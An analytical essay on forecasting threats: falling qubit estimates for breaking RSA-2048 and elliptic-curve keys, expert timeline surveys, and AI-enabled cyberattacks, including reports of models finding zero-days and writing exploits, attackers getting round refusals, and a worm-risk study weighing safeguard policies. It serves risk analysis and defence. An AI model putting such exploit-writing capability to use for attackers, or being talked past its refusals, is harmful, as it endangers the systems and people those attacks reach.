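Between the 2012 and 2025 estimates, the number of qubits required fell a thousandfold under broadly similar hardware assumptions, halving about every 1.3 years. A list of the largest numbers factored does not show this progress. But Gidney saw no way to cut the requirement by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions, and did not expect a large enough machine by 2030.

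Cain, Xu and colleagues did change the assumptions in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), which studies machines made of individual atoms. Lasers can move any atom next to any other, which allows much denser error correction than a fixed grid does. One of their codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, fewer than four for each logical qubit. Cain and several co-authors work at Oratomic, a company in Pasadena.

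These machines would be slow. Cain and colleagues assume that one round of error checking takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than Gidney assumes for superconducting circuits, and recent experiments took several milliseconds on smaller systems. With 26,000 atoms, breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take about 10 days. The 10,000 qubits in the title would be enough to break one key, but it would take perhaps a hundred times longer, or nearly three years. Breaking RSA-2048 in 97 days would require about 102,000 atoms.

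Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) appeared in the same month and concerned faster, superconducting machines. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) summarises its result as 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, and a running time of minutes. Google's researchers kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing the details. Valsorda thought the secrecy was pointless because other people would work out the circuits long before anyone could run them. In June 2026 an independent group openly published a design with similar resource requirements.

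Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have kept falling since the summer. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated that 22,593 "cat" qubits could do it, or about 45,000 in a less favourable case. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits built so that one of the two basic kinds of error is very rare. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes the Pinnacle design, which needs fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA-2048.

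| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 atoms | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 atoms | 10 days |
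| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Up to 30,000 cat qubits | 1 hour |

Better methods explain only part of the thousandfold drop in this table over seven years. They account for all of the drop from 20 million qubits to a million, but much of the later drop came from assuming hardware that nobody has built at that scale. A smaller machine could turn out to be harder to build than a larger one. Using atoms as qubits, researchers have computed on up to 500 and have separately held about 6,100 in place without computing on them.

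There is less reason to doubt the algorithm itself. In July 2026, *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* gave computer-checked proofs for attacks on RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve, and counted the logical resources the attacks need. These counts ignore noise, so questions about the hardware remain open.

A rough projection shows how much the choice of qubit estimate matters. Gershteyn and Alber assume the best machine's qubit count doubles every 1 to 2.5 years. Going from 1,200 qubits to Google's estimate of 500,000 takes 8.7 doublings, which would happen between about 2035 and 2048. Going from 500 atoms to 26,000 takes 5.7 doublings, which gives 2032 to 2040. Gershteyn and Alber would add 2 to 12 years for turning enough raw qubits into a working error-corrected machine.

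### Whether factoring 35 is a fair test

In a passage that Valsorda quotes, Aaronson answers the factoring argument by comparing it to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce "at least a small nuclear explosion". A chain reaction dies out without enough uranium or plutonium to sustain it, so the physicists could not have worked up to a big bomb through a series of tiny ones. Quantum computers face a similar barrier because, without error correction, noise ruins any long calculation, and an honest attempt to factor 35 is already long for today's machines. Once error correction works well, factoring larger numbers mostly requires more of the same equipment.

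The analogy explains why a flat record since 2001 is weak evidence that quantum computers will never break encryption. It is limited, though, because the physicists of 1943 already had intermediate results. In December 1942 a reactor in Chicago had sustained a chain reaction, which proved the central idea without an explosion. A sceptic who accepts Aaronson's comparison can reasonably ask for the quantum equivalent of that reactor. A logical qubit that outlives its physical parts is a good candidate, but a single logical qubit that only stores data is still far from a thousand that calculate.

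The other limit is that factoring gets harder gradually. Gidney and Ekerå estimate that factoring a number with n binary digits takes about 3n logical qubits and 0.3n³ Toffoli gates, which are the resource-intensive operations. These formulas are rough for small numbers, but they show many possible milestones between factoring 35 and factoring RSA-2048.

| Number to factor | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
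| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 binary digits, the easier version of Gutmann and Neuhaus's test | 390 | 0.6 million |
| 256 binary digits, the harder version | 770 | 5 million |
| 2,048 binary digits (RSA-2048) | 6,190 | 2.6 billion |

Most of Aaronson's objection therefore doesn't apply to Gutmann and Neuhaus's test. A machine that could break RSA-2048 would pass the test easily, and a much smaller one could pass it sooner. Some of the people estimating what the attack would require also want an intermediate target. One proposed in the October estimate for cat qubits is a 512-bit problem related to factoring, which would take about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes.

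The test might not give much warning. By these formulas, RSA-2048 needs 16 times as many logical qubits as the easier version. If the number of logical qubits doubled every year, RSA-2048 would be broken four years after the test was passed, and a better algorithm could shorten that gap. The builders might also skip the test or pass it in secret, much as fission researchers stopped publishing in Aaronson's other comparison.

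### What would count against each side

The lack of a factoring record will become stronger evidence for the sceptics as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a CRQC will exist by 2035. If one will exist by then, there might be a 95% chance that nobody passes Gutmann and Neuhaus's test by the end of 2026. If none will, a pass is almost impossible. The absence of a pass by the end of 2026 would therefore lower the forecast only to 29%. Now suppose nobody has passed the test by the end of 2033, and the chance of that was only 30% if a CRQC will exist by 2035. The same calculation then lowers the original 30% forecast to 11%. These inputs are invented, but almost any reasonable ones produce the same pattern.

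Sceptics should become more worried if:

- logical qubits keep getting more reliable as engineers enlarge them, on machines with hundreds of logical qubits instead of one or a few;
- someone runs millions of error-corrected operations in a row, whatever the calculation;
- any group passes Gutmann and Neuhaus's test.

The worried experts should become less worried if:

- error rates stop falling as machines grow, for example because some disturbances hit many qubits at once and error correction cannot cope with them;
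- hundreds of good logical qubits exist for several years and still nobody factors a 128-digit binary number;
- builders of atom or cat-qubit machines find that the assumptions behind the 2026 estimates don't hold at scale, which would push the requirement back towards a million.

Falling estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption should not be enough to prove the worried experts right, because they don't measure how fast anyone is getting closer to building one.

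### The Global Risk Institute's survey

Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, and published the results in March 2026 as *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, a company that specialises in post-quantum security. The experts estimated the chance that someone would build a quantum computer able to factor an RSA-2048 number in under 24 hours. Their average estimate was 28% to 49% within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15.

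The range of 28% to 49% looks like a margin of error, but it isn't one, and it doesn't show how far the experts disagreed either. Each expert picked a range from a list, such as 30% to 70%. The lower figure averages the bottoms of the chosen ranges, and the upper figure averages the tops. If all 26 had chosen the middle range, the report would have given 30% to 70%, even though everyone agreed. Ivezic gives enough of the answers to reconstruct the 10-year result:

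| Chance within 10 years | Experts |
| --- | --- |
| 5% or less | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 6 |
| 30% to 70% | 7 |
| Over 70% | 6 |

About a quarter of the panel thought a CRQC within 10 years very unlikely, and almost as many thought it likely. Averaging their estimates hides this split. An organisation with an action threshold of 10% would get opposite advice from the 7 experts in the top row and the 13 in the bottom two.

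The labels confuse people as well. The report calls the upper figure "optimistic" because quantum physicists hope for early success, but early success is bad news for anyone who relies on encryption. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein complained about this in a 2025 mailing-list discussion of *"The status of quantum computer development"*, a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The study had called a 16-year estimate conservative. Readers took this differently, and Kaveh Bashiri, a co-author, had to explain that it meant a CRQC was highly likely within 16 years.

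The 10-year figure has risen. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, gave 19% to 34%, and the upper figure the year before was 31%. A jump from 34% to 49% in one year looks dramatic, but two things could account for much of it without anyone changing their mind:

- **The window moved.** "Within 10 years" ended in 2034 for one survey and in 2035 for the next. The latest upper figure rises from 49% at 10 years to 70% at 15, or about 4 points for each extra year, so moving the window by a year should add about that much.
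- **The panel shrank.** Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* drew on 37 experts, the 2024 edition on 32 and the latest on 26. If the six who left after 2024 had all answered 5% or less, their departure alone would have raised the upper figure from 34% to about 41%. Nobody has shown that they did, but a panel this small can't rule it out.

According to Ivezic, the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances of a code-breaking quantum computer by the mid-2030s than the latest one does. Mosca and Piani attribute the later dip to the pandemic, when investors became more cautious and some research paused. Expert estimates for the same date have since risen again, a pattern that doesn't fit well with the idea that experts have grown steadily more alarmed.

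Nobody on the panel was based in China, which the report treats as the country most likely to challenge North America's lead. The experts also answered before the Google and Oratomic papers came out, so the survey may understate how worried they are now.

The survey's 24-hour limit excludes Gidney's million-qubit machine, which would take about five days, as well as the Oratomic machine that would take 97 days and the cat-qubit machine that would take three days. Yet Valsorda argues that an attacker who broke just one key a month could do catastrophic damage. An expert could therefore give the survey a low probability and still expect an attacker with a slower machine to be breaking important keys by 2035.

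### Other forecasts

Bernstein (2026) is more worried than the survey's average. In April 2026 he restated his 2023 forecast of a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer will break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one will by 2032. He also said in 2023 that people often ignore improvements in algorithms. Gidney's result two years later supports that point, though it doesn't show that his dates are right.

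Aaronson wrote in the same month that some of the hardware specialists he trusts most now thought a machine able to break deployed encryption should be possible by around 2029. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doubts such early dates and has a bet with Valsorda.

Gershteyn and Alber combined the Global Risk Institute's surveys with a model of hardware progress and estimated a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. The surveys centred on 2038 to 2040 and the hardware model on about 2052. They weighted the two equally because they had no good reason to prefer either. When they raised the surveys' weight from a quarter to three quarters, the estimated chance by 2035 rose from 8% to 24%.

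Their hardware model may underestimate the pace of progress. It assumes that the number of qubits required halves every 4 to 20 years, but from 2012 to 2025 it halved about every 1.3 years. However, Gidney doubts that another tenfold cut is possible under the same assumptions, which is a reason to expect slower progress for superconducting machines.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
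| Hallam-Baker, 2024 | A CRQC within a decade | 1% or slightly more |
| Gershteyn and Alber, 2026 | A CRQC by 2035 | About 17% |
| Mosca and Piani's panel, published 2026 | RSA-2048 broken in under 24 hours, within 10 years | 28% to 49% |
| Bernstein, 2023 | A public machine that breaks RSA-2048, by 2032 | 50% |

### The December 2026 joint statement

In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but neither factoring records nor qubit estimates would have revealed them.

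The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They support the government's call to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

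The statement does not name the weakened schemes or describe what an attack would require. It also contains no news about quantum hardware, so it is not a reason to change a forecast of when a CRQC will exist.

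## Split the threat into steps: AI-enabled attacks

Anthropic and OpenAI's December 2026 announcements of weaknesses in cryptography are part of a wider dispute about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with access to an AI system. People on both sides tend to treat three claims as one: that AI models can find and exploit software flaws, that attackers use the models, and that AI has increased the total harm from attacks. There is now very strong evidence that models can find and exploit flaws, and good evidence that attackers use them. The evidence that AI has increased total harm is much weaker.

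### What changed with Claude Mythos

In 2025 a security expert could reasonably say that AI was not yet a serious problem. Halstead and Righetti write in their GovAI study of worms that the best models of that year were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them. Attackers mostly used AI to work faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that AI had made attackers more productive in late 2025 at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Experts who were more worried could point to the espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI had done most of the work, but that was one campaign, probably run by a state.

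On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), one of them 27 years old, across every major operating system and web browser. The bigger change was in writing exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times for the same flaws. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, and at first gave it to about 150 vetted organisations so they could repair their software.

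Sceptics narrowed their case without giving it up. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fears about autonomous AI attacks "understandable, but misplaced". It argues that AI mainly makes existing methods faster and cheaper, and that defenders who prepare for AI-made zero-days may neglect stolen passwords and convincing fake emails. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions involved no malware. On this view, AI most helps moderately skilled attackers, such as ransomware gangs and North Korea's hackers, who can check a model's output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. Beginners often can't spot a model's mistakes, and the strongest states could already do most of this without help.

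CSIS also described a significant gap, "for now", between what models could do in a laboratory and what attackers were doing with them. The gap has since narrowed.

### The evidence for each claim

People outside Anthropic soon got strong results with models that anyone could use. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October, researchers at the security company XBOW took six days to build an attack on Chrome that let them run their own code on a Windows computer. Google has fixed the three flaws involved. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, described finding a real flaw in six hours with two free models and no coding experience. The flaw was in an add-on used by more than 40,000 WordPress websites, so it was worth far less to an attacker than a way into Chrome.

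XBOW's researchers are specialists and Otto's flaw was modest, so neither case shows whether a moderately skilled person can now produce a very powerful exploit. The worm estimates below depend most on that question.

The same ability helps defenders. Researchers used AI to discover a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes the race to patch it as details leaked and attempted attacks surged.

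The most detailed evidence about attackers comes from Anthropic, which sells the models it studied. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

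Most of these people used AI to prepare. Of the 832, 69% used it to develop malware or other tools, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in scores may partly reflect better detection. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 56% is not an estimate for attackers in general. The score measures how concerning an account is, not how much damage its owner did.

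By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was also describing a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use of AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented that by finding it first. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state hackers and criminals were increasingly adopting AI, including systems of several AI agents working together. These reports weaken the claim that autonomous attacks are still mostly hypothetical, but a few cases don't show how common such attacks are.

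Even good evidence that attackers use AI is weak evidence that attacks have increased. CSIS cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. But if a gang that launches a hundred attacks every year starts writing its emails with a chatbot, all hundred would count as attacks by an AI-using adversary, even if the number of victims stayed the same.

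Losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But the figures do not separate losses that involved AI from the rest.

In the same survey, from May and June 2026, the median expert forecast that these losses would reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Those forecasts imply growth of about 14% and 22% a year, both slower than the roughly 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Something other than AI could easily have caused much of the recent doubling.

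### Multiplying the factors

The three claims are easier to keep apart when a forecaster writes the risk as a product, a method forecasters call decomposition. The expected harm in a year is the number of people who might attack, times the share who are willing, times the share of those who are able, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success.

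The numbers below are invented. Two experts agree on how many people have the relevant background and how much a successful attack costs. On each of the other four factors, the worried expert's figure is twice the sceptic's.

| Factor | Sceptic | Worried expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the relevant background | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share willing to attack | 1% | 2% |
| Share of those who are able | 10% | 20% |
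| Attempts per person per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 1 | 16 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $160 million |

Neither expert would find the other's estimate of any single factor absurd, since nobody can measure these things to within a factor of two. But the four twofold differences multiply, so the totals differ sixteenfold. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and stops half the attacks would save $80 million by the worried expert's figures and $5 million by the sceptic's, so the worried expert would recommend buying it and the sceptic would not.

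The gap is this wide only because all the differences are in the same direction. Suppose each of a forecaster's four guesses is equally likely to be twice too high or twice too low, independently of the others. Of the 16 possible combinations, 6 cancel out, 8 make the final estimate wrong by a factor of four, and only 2 make it wrong by a factor of sixteen. Independent errors therefore distort the estimate less than one might expect. But someone who is generally worried about AI will probably choose high figures for all four guesses, and a general sceptic will probably choose low ones.

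Splitting the threat into steps also shows which estimates each kind of evidence can change. A laboratory test of a model is evidence about ability and perhaps about the chance of success. Banned accounts are evidence about how many people try and what they try. Neither shows much about willingness, since a person with no wish to attack a hospital won't start wanting to because it has become easier. If the two experts agree that they differ mainly about ability, they can look for a test of ability and stop arguing about the total.

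Halstead and Righetti cite research in which splitting an estimate into parts sometimes made it more accurate. They also cite research in which simple models matched or beat complex ones, especially when data were scarce. Together, these findings support splitting an estimate into a few factors rather than dozens.

### GovAI's study of worms

Halstead and Righetti applied this method to worms that destroy data, such as the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. They argue that the main obstacle to building such a worm is getting what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs with an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million systems. The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year developing the best-known exploit behind both worms, and brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for exploits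 of this quality.

They and the Forecasting Research Institute invited 33 people to a survey and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave, in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered the second, in December and January. Participants read a 16-page background paper that left out the authors' own estimates to avoid influencing their answers.

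The survey compared two scenarios. In the first, AI made no further progress. In the second, a study had found that the best AI models let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers write elite exploits, given three months of full-time work. Participants were told to assume that anyone could download these models and that the models refused no requests.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
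| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, if AI enables elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI enables elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups agree much more closely on the increase than on the starting point. The experts' estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm rises 3.5-fold and the superforecasters' rises threefold, but the experts' estimates are more than twice as high throughout. Halstead and Righetti reject the $10 billion and $15 billion starting figures as implausible, because past worms imply about $1 billion a year. They multiply ability, willingness and damage to estimate the extra harm from the first big worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with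 wide uncertainty. They conclude that people agree on the size of the risk to within about a factor of ten.

That agreement is loose, and the estimates behind it differ far more. Respondents in the second wave estimated the probability that at least one attacker of each type would release a worm within a year if able to. They also estimated the probability that an attacker of each type could write an elite exploit with a year's work and no further progress in AI.

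| Type of attacker | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters | Able: authors | Able: experts | Able: superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| State team of 100, such as North Korea's | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% | 27% | 70% |
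| Leading state's team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Everyone agrees that some hobbyists would release a worm but practically none can build one, and that the leading states can. They disagree sharply about whether a state would release one, and about both the willingness and the ability of the attackers in between. Individual answers varied even more than the medians. Some experts gave second-rank states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while others gave more than 50%. Some of the apparent agreement about ability is artificial, because the authors moved their own estimates for the middle groups towards the survey's.

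The authors estimate that willingness is low for several reasons. Criminal groups could probably have built destructive worms between 1998 and 2008, but they never released one intended to cause national-scale damage, partly because that much attention leads to arrests. North Korea collected only about $250,000 from WannaCry but stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack, so it has little financial reason to try another worm. Russia's NotPetya worm also damaged Russian companies. But a war could make a state more willing to release a destructive worm.

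A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. It multiplies each group's medians, including its estimates for the remaining work of building a worm, and combines the five types of attacker. With no further progress in AI, the chance of at least one major worm in a year comes to about 4% for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Two worms since 2009 imply a yearly chance of 13%. Almost all of the experts' figure comes from states, mostly the leading ones. The superforecasters' figure comes about equally from criminal teams and second-rank states, with a smaller share from leading states. The experts' medians rest on four people, so one different answer could change their total a lot.

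### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The survey also asked how much each of two policies would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm if AI enabled elite exploits. Under the first, companies would keep their models on their own servers, train them to refuse dangerous requests and guard against attempts to bypass the refusals. Under the second, four large software companies and three vetted groups of vulnerability researchers would get unrestricted models four months before everyone else.

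The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that either policy would reduce the risk compared with releasing the models to everyone at once, but individual estimates of the reduction varied widely. They expected refusals to stop mainly hobbyists and lone professionals, since stronger attackers could get round them or steal the model. People who fear lone hackers therefore have more reason to want refusals than people who think the danger comes from leading states.

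Several participants doubted that a four-month head start was enough. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months. If it takes three months, a flaw that defenders find in the second month would still be unpatched on many machines when attackers got the model. Some participants also argued that eventually releasing the model would cancel much of the benefit.

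AI helps least with the last step of a repair, which is getting the patch installed. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly argues that AI can speed up much of an attacker's work, while defenders still have to coordinate across teams and avoid breaking their own systems. It forecasts that attackers will gain in the near term and that defenders could gain in the long run. Halstead and Righetti also expect the risk from worms to rise in the first weeks or months after a more capable model comes out, but they are unsure about the longer term, when companies can use the same models to remove flaws before selling their software.

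### Forecasts that aged quickly

In the summer of 2025, participants also forecast when AI would give a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers the ability to write elite exploits. The study's summary gives medians of 2029 for superforecasters and 2031 for experts, but a later chapter gives 2030 and 2032. Mythos arrived less than a year after they answered, and Halstead and Righetti wrote that the forecasts "now appear conservative".

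It is less clear that the threshold has already been passed. By the time of the study, none of the exploits Anthropic had described met all four conditions for an elite exploit. They came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, not lone hackers working for three months. But Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would pass the threshold if anyone could download it without safeguards. By September, companies were already using downloadable Chinese models with similar abilities, so the scenario that tripled the risk estimate in the survey may already be close to reality. We still lack evidence from the trial described in that scenario, in which ordinary hackers get the model and researchers count how many succeed.

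### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers a wider range of attacks in more detail. It presents nine risk models for attacks ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to leading states spying on governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

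The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 goals, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They kept only the goals essential to the given type of attack and asked how likely the attacker was to achieve each one, given success at the previous one. Where either of two methods would be enough, they combined the two probabilities with the formula P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. For example, two methods that each work 20% of the time give a 36% chance of success.

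The researchers first estimated these quantities without AI, using past incidents and expert review. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two standard tests of hacking ability. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, a plausible range, and their confidence that the true value fell within it. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and estimated again. A single risk model required about 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other risk models the researchers had an AI model play five invented experts.

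The researchers combined the answers in a way that avoids the common mistake of averaging each factor separately. Suppose expert A expects 1,000 clumsy attempts a year with a 1% chance of success, and expert B expects 10 careful attempts with a 50% chance. A predicts 10 successful attacks and B predicts 5. Averaging each factor gives 505 attempts with a 25.5% chance, or about 129 successful attacks, far more than either expert predicts. The researchers instead had a computer pick one expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiply the values, and repeat the process many times. Each result then reflects one person's consistent view, and the spread of results shows how much the experts disagree. A single average, like the one in the quantum survey, would hide that disagreement.

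In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm, and an AI that could do every task in the two tests increased it much more. No single factor accounted for the increase across the models. The experts disagreed most about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage, and less about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The AI-simulated experts came within 6% of the humans' probabilities on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. For the ransomware model, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The totals for the other eight models may therefore be too low.

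### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The most common objection is false precision. A forecast of 41% is the median of at most eight people's judgements about a hypothetical event, not a measurement. The objection is fair, and the researchers largely accept it. Halstead and Righetti offer their results as a guide to the order of magnitude, and the researchers behind the nine models advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. But an expert who says only that the risk is "significant" is just as uncertain, and nobody can find out why. Here, if protection is worthwhile at 38% but not at 4%, the table of medians shows that states' willingness is the estimate to examine.

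Leaving out a step that an attacker must complete makes the estimate too high. Anyone could use the NSA exploits that leaked in 2017, but only states turned them into worms as damaging as WannaCry and NotPetya before most computers had the patch, so the remaining work must have been hard for everyone else. Splitting an attack into too many steps can make the estimate too low. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give only 35% overall, so a forecaster who keeps splitting steps and never dares to write 99% can make almost any threat look unlikely. Leaving out a route also makes the estimate too low. Reviewers of the GovAI study pointed out that a worm might combine several weaker exploits, or spread with some help from its victims, and so need no elite exploit.

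A list of steps can also miss what is new about an attack. Guru and colleagues gave the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign the maximum score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack with little human help, and MITRE ATT&CK had no category for that.

The hardest problem is that the factors are linked. If four steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, an attacker completes all of them 6% of the time. But an attacker skilled enough for the first step is probably good at the others. If the chances are 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%, each given success at the step before, the attacker completes all four 32% of the time, about five times as often. AI strengthens these links, because a model that is good at writing exploits will probably also be good at the rest of the programming.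 The nine models use the chance of each step given success at the previous one, which solves much of this problem if the people estimating those chances really do assume the earlier success.

A similar problem affects GovAI's figures for lone professionals. The study treated all attackers of one type as equally able and considered only whether at least one would be willing, not how many. Suppose AI leaves 2% of lone professionals able to build a worm. The chance that at least one willing person is able to build it is 4% if two people in the world are willing, and 87% if a hundred are. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

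Multiplication also fails when a forecaster writes zero for something that is merely unknown. A person with a working exploit and no known plan to use it would get a risk of zero. Guru and colleagues therefore add their components instead, so that such a person still gets attention, but the score then no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed. A sum works for deciding whom to investigate, while an organisation deciding how much to spend needs the product, with a small number in place of the zero.

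The best protection against all these errors is to estimate the total directly as well, as GovAI's participants did, and to compare both estimates with the historical record. When the experts' medians imply a 38% yearly chance of a major worm and the record suggests 13%, someone should work out which factor accounts for the difference.

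## Ask what each expert gains or loses by warning

Once experts have put a number on each step of a threat, it is easier to see which numbers their interests could have influenced. Besides money, which people usually think of first, an expert's reputation, loyalty to colleagues and the cases the expert happens to see can sway an estimate. These influences affect sceptics as much as people who warn.

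| Pressure | Reasons to warn | Reasons to dismiss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | A vendor sells the protection, or an agency wants a bigger budget | A manager would have to pay for the repairs, or a rival wants a competitor's product to look ordinary |
| Reputation | People remember who missed a disaster | Debunking looks clever, and most predicted disasters don't happen |
| Selection | Consultants mostly see organisations in trouble | People who run quiet systems rarely see one fail |
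| Group loyalty | Colleagues have spent years fixing the problem | Colleagues distrust the companies or governments that are warning |

Seeing only the big problems can mislead an expert who has nothing to sell. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, in Communications of the ACM, uses this effect to explain why some people who knew software well expected a disaster in 2000. Clients call in a guru only when they have a big problem, so after a few years the guru stops believing that ordinary programmers can fix things.

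Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have an intruder in their network. Forty of the 50 notice something odd and call a consultant, and 10 of the other 950 call one as a precaution. The consultant finds intruders at 80% of the companies visited, though only 5% of all the companies have one. Henry Harrison, technical director of the British security company Detica, said in 2011 that most of the organisations it had gone to look at had an intruder (Information Age, *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica*, 2011). That may be true of Detica's clients and still be a poor guide to how common intruders are at other organisations.

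Loyalty can also affect an expert's judgment, as in the ACM column celebrating practising programmers. The columnist guesses, without giving data, that 99% of the money for Y2K repairs was well spent.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose people would blame an expert 20 times as much for missing a disaster as for raising a false alarm. If a false alarm brings 1 unit of blame and the expert thinks the chance of disaster is p, the expected blame is 1 − p for warning and 20p for staying silent. Warning is the safer choice for the expert when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

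Now take three experts who all think the chance is 6%, but who expect different amounts of blame:

| Blame for a miss, compared with a false alarm | Warns when the chance is above | What this expert does at 6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% | Warns |
| 5 times as much | 16.7% | Says nothing |
| The same | 50% | Says nothing, or calls it hype |

The experts agree exactly about the threat, but a listener would think they disagreed widely. The first expert will look like an alarmist, because about 94 of every 100 threats with a 6% chance never happen. The third will usually look wise. Even someone who dismisses 20 unrelated threats, each with a 5% chance of happening, has a 36% chance of never being wrong.

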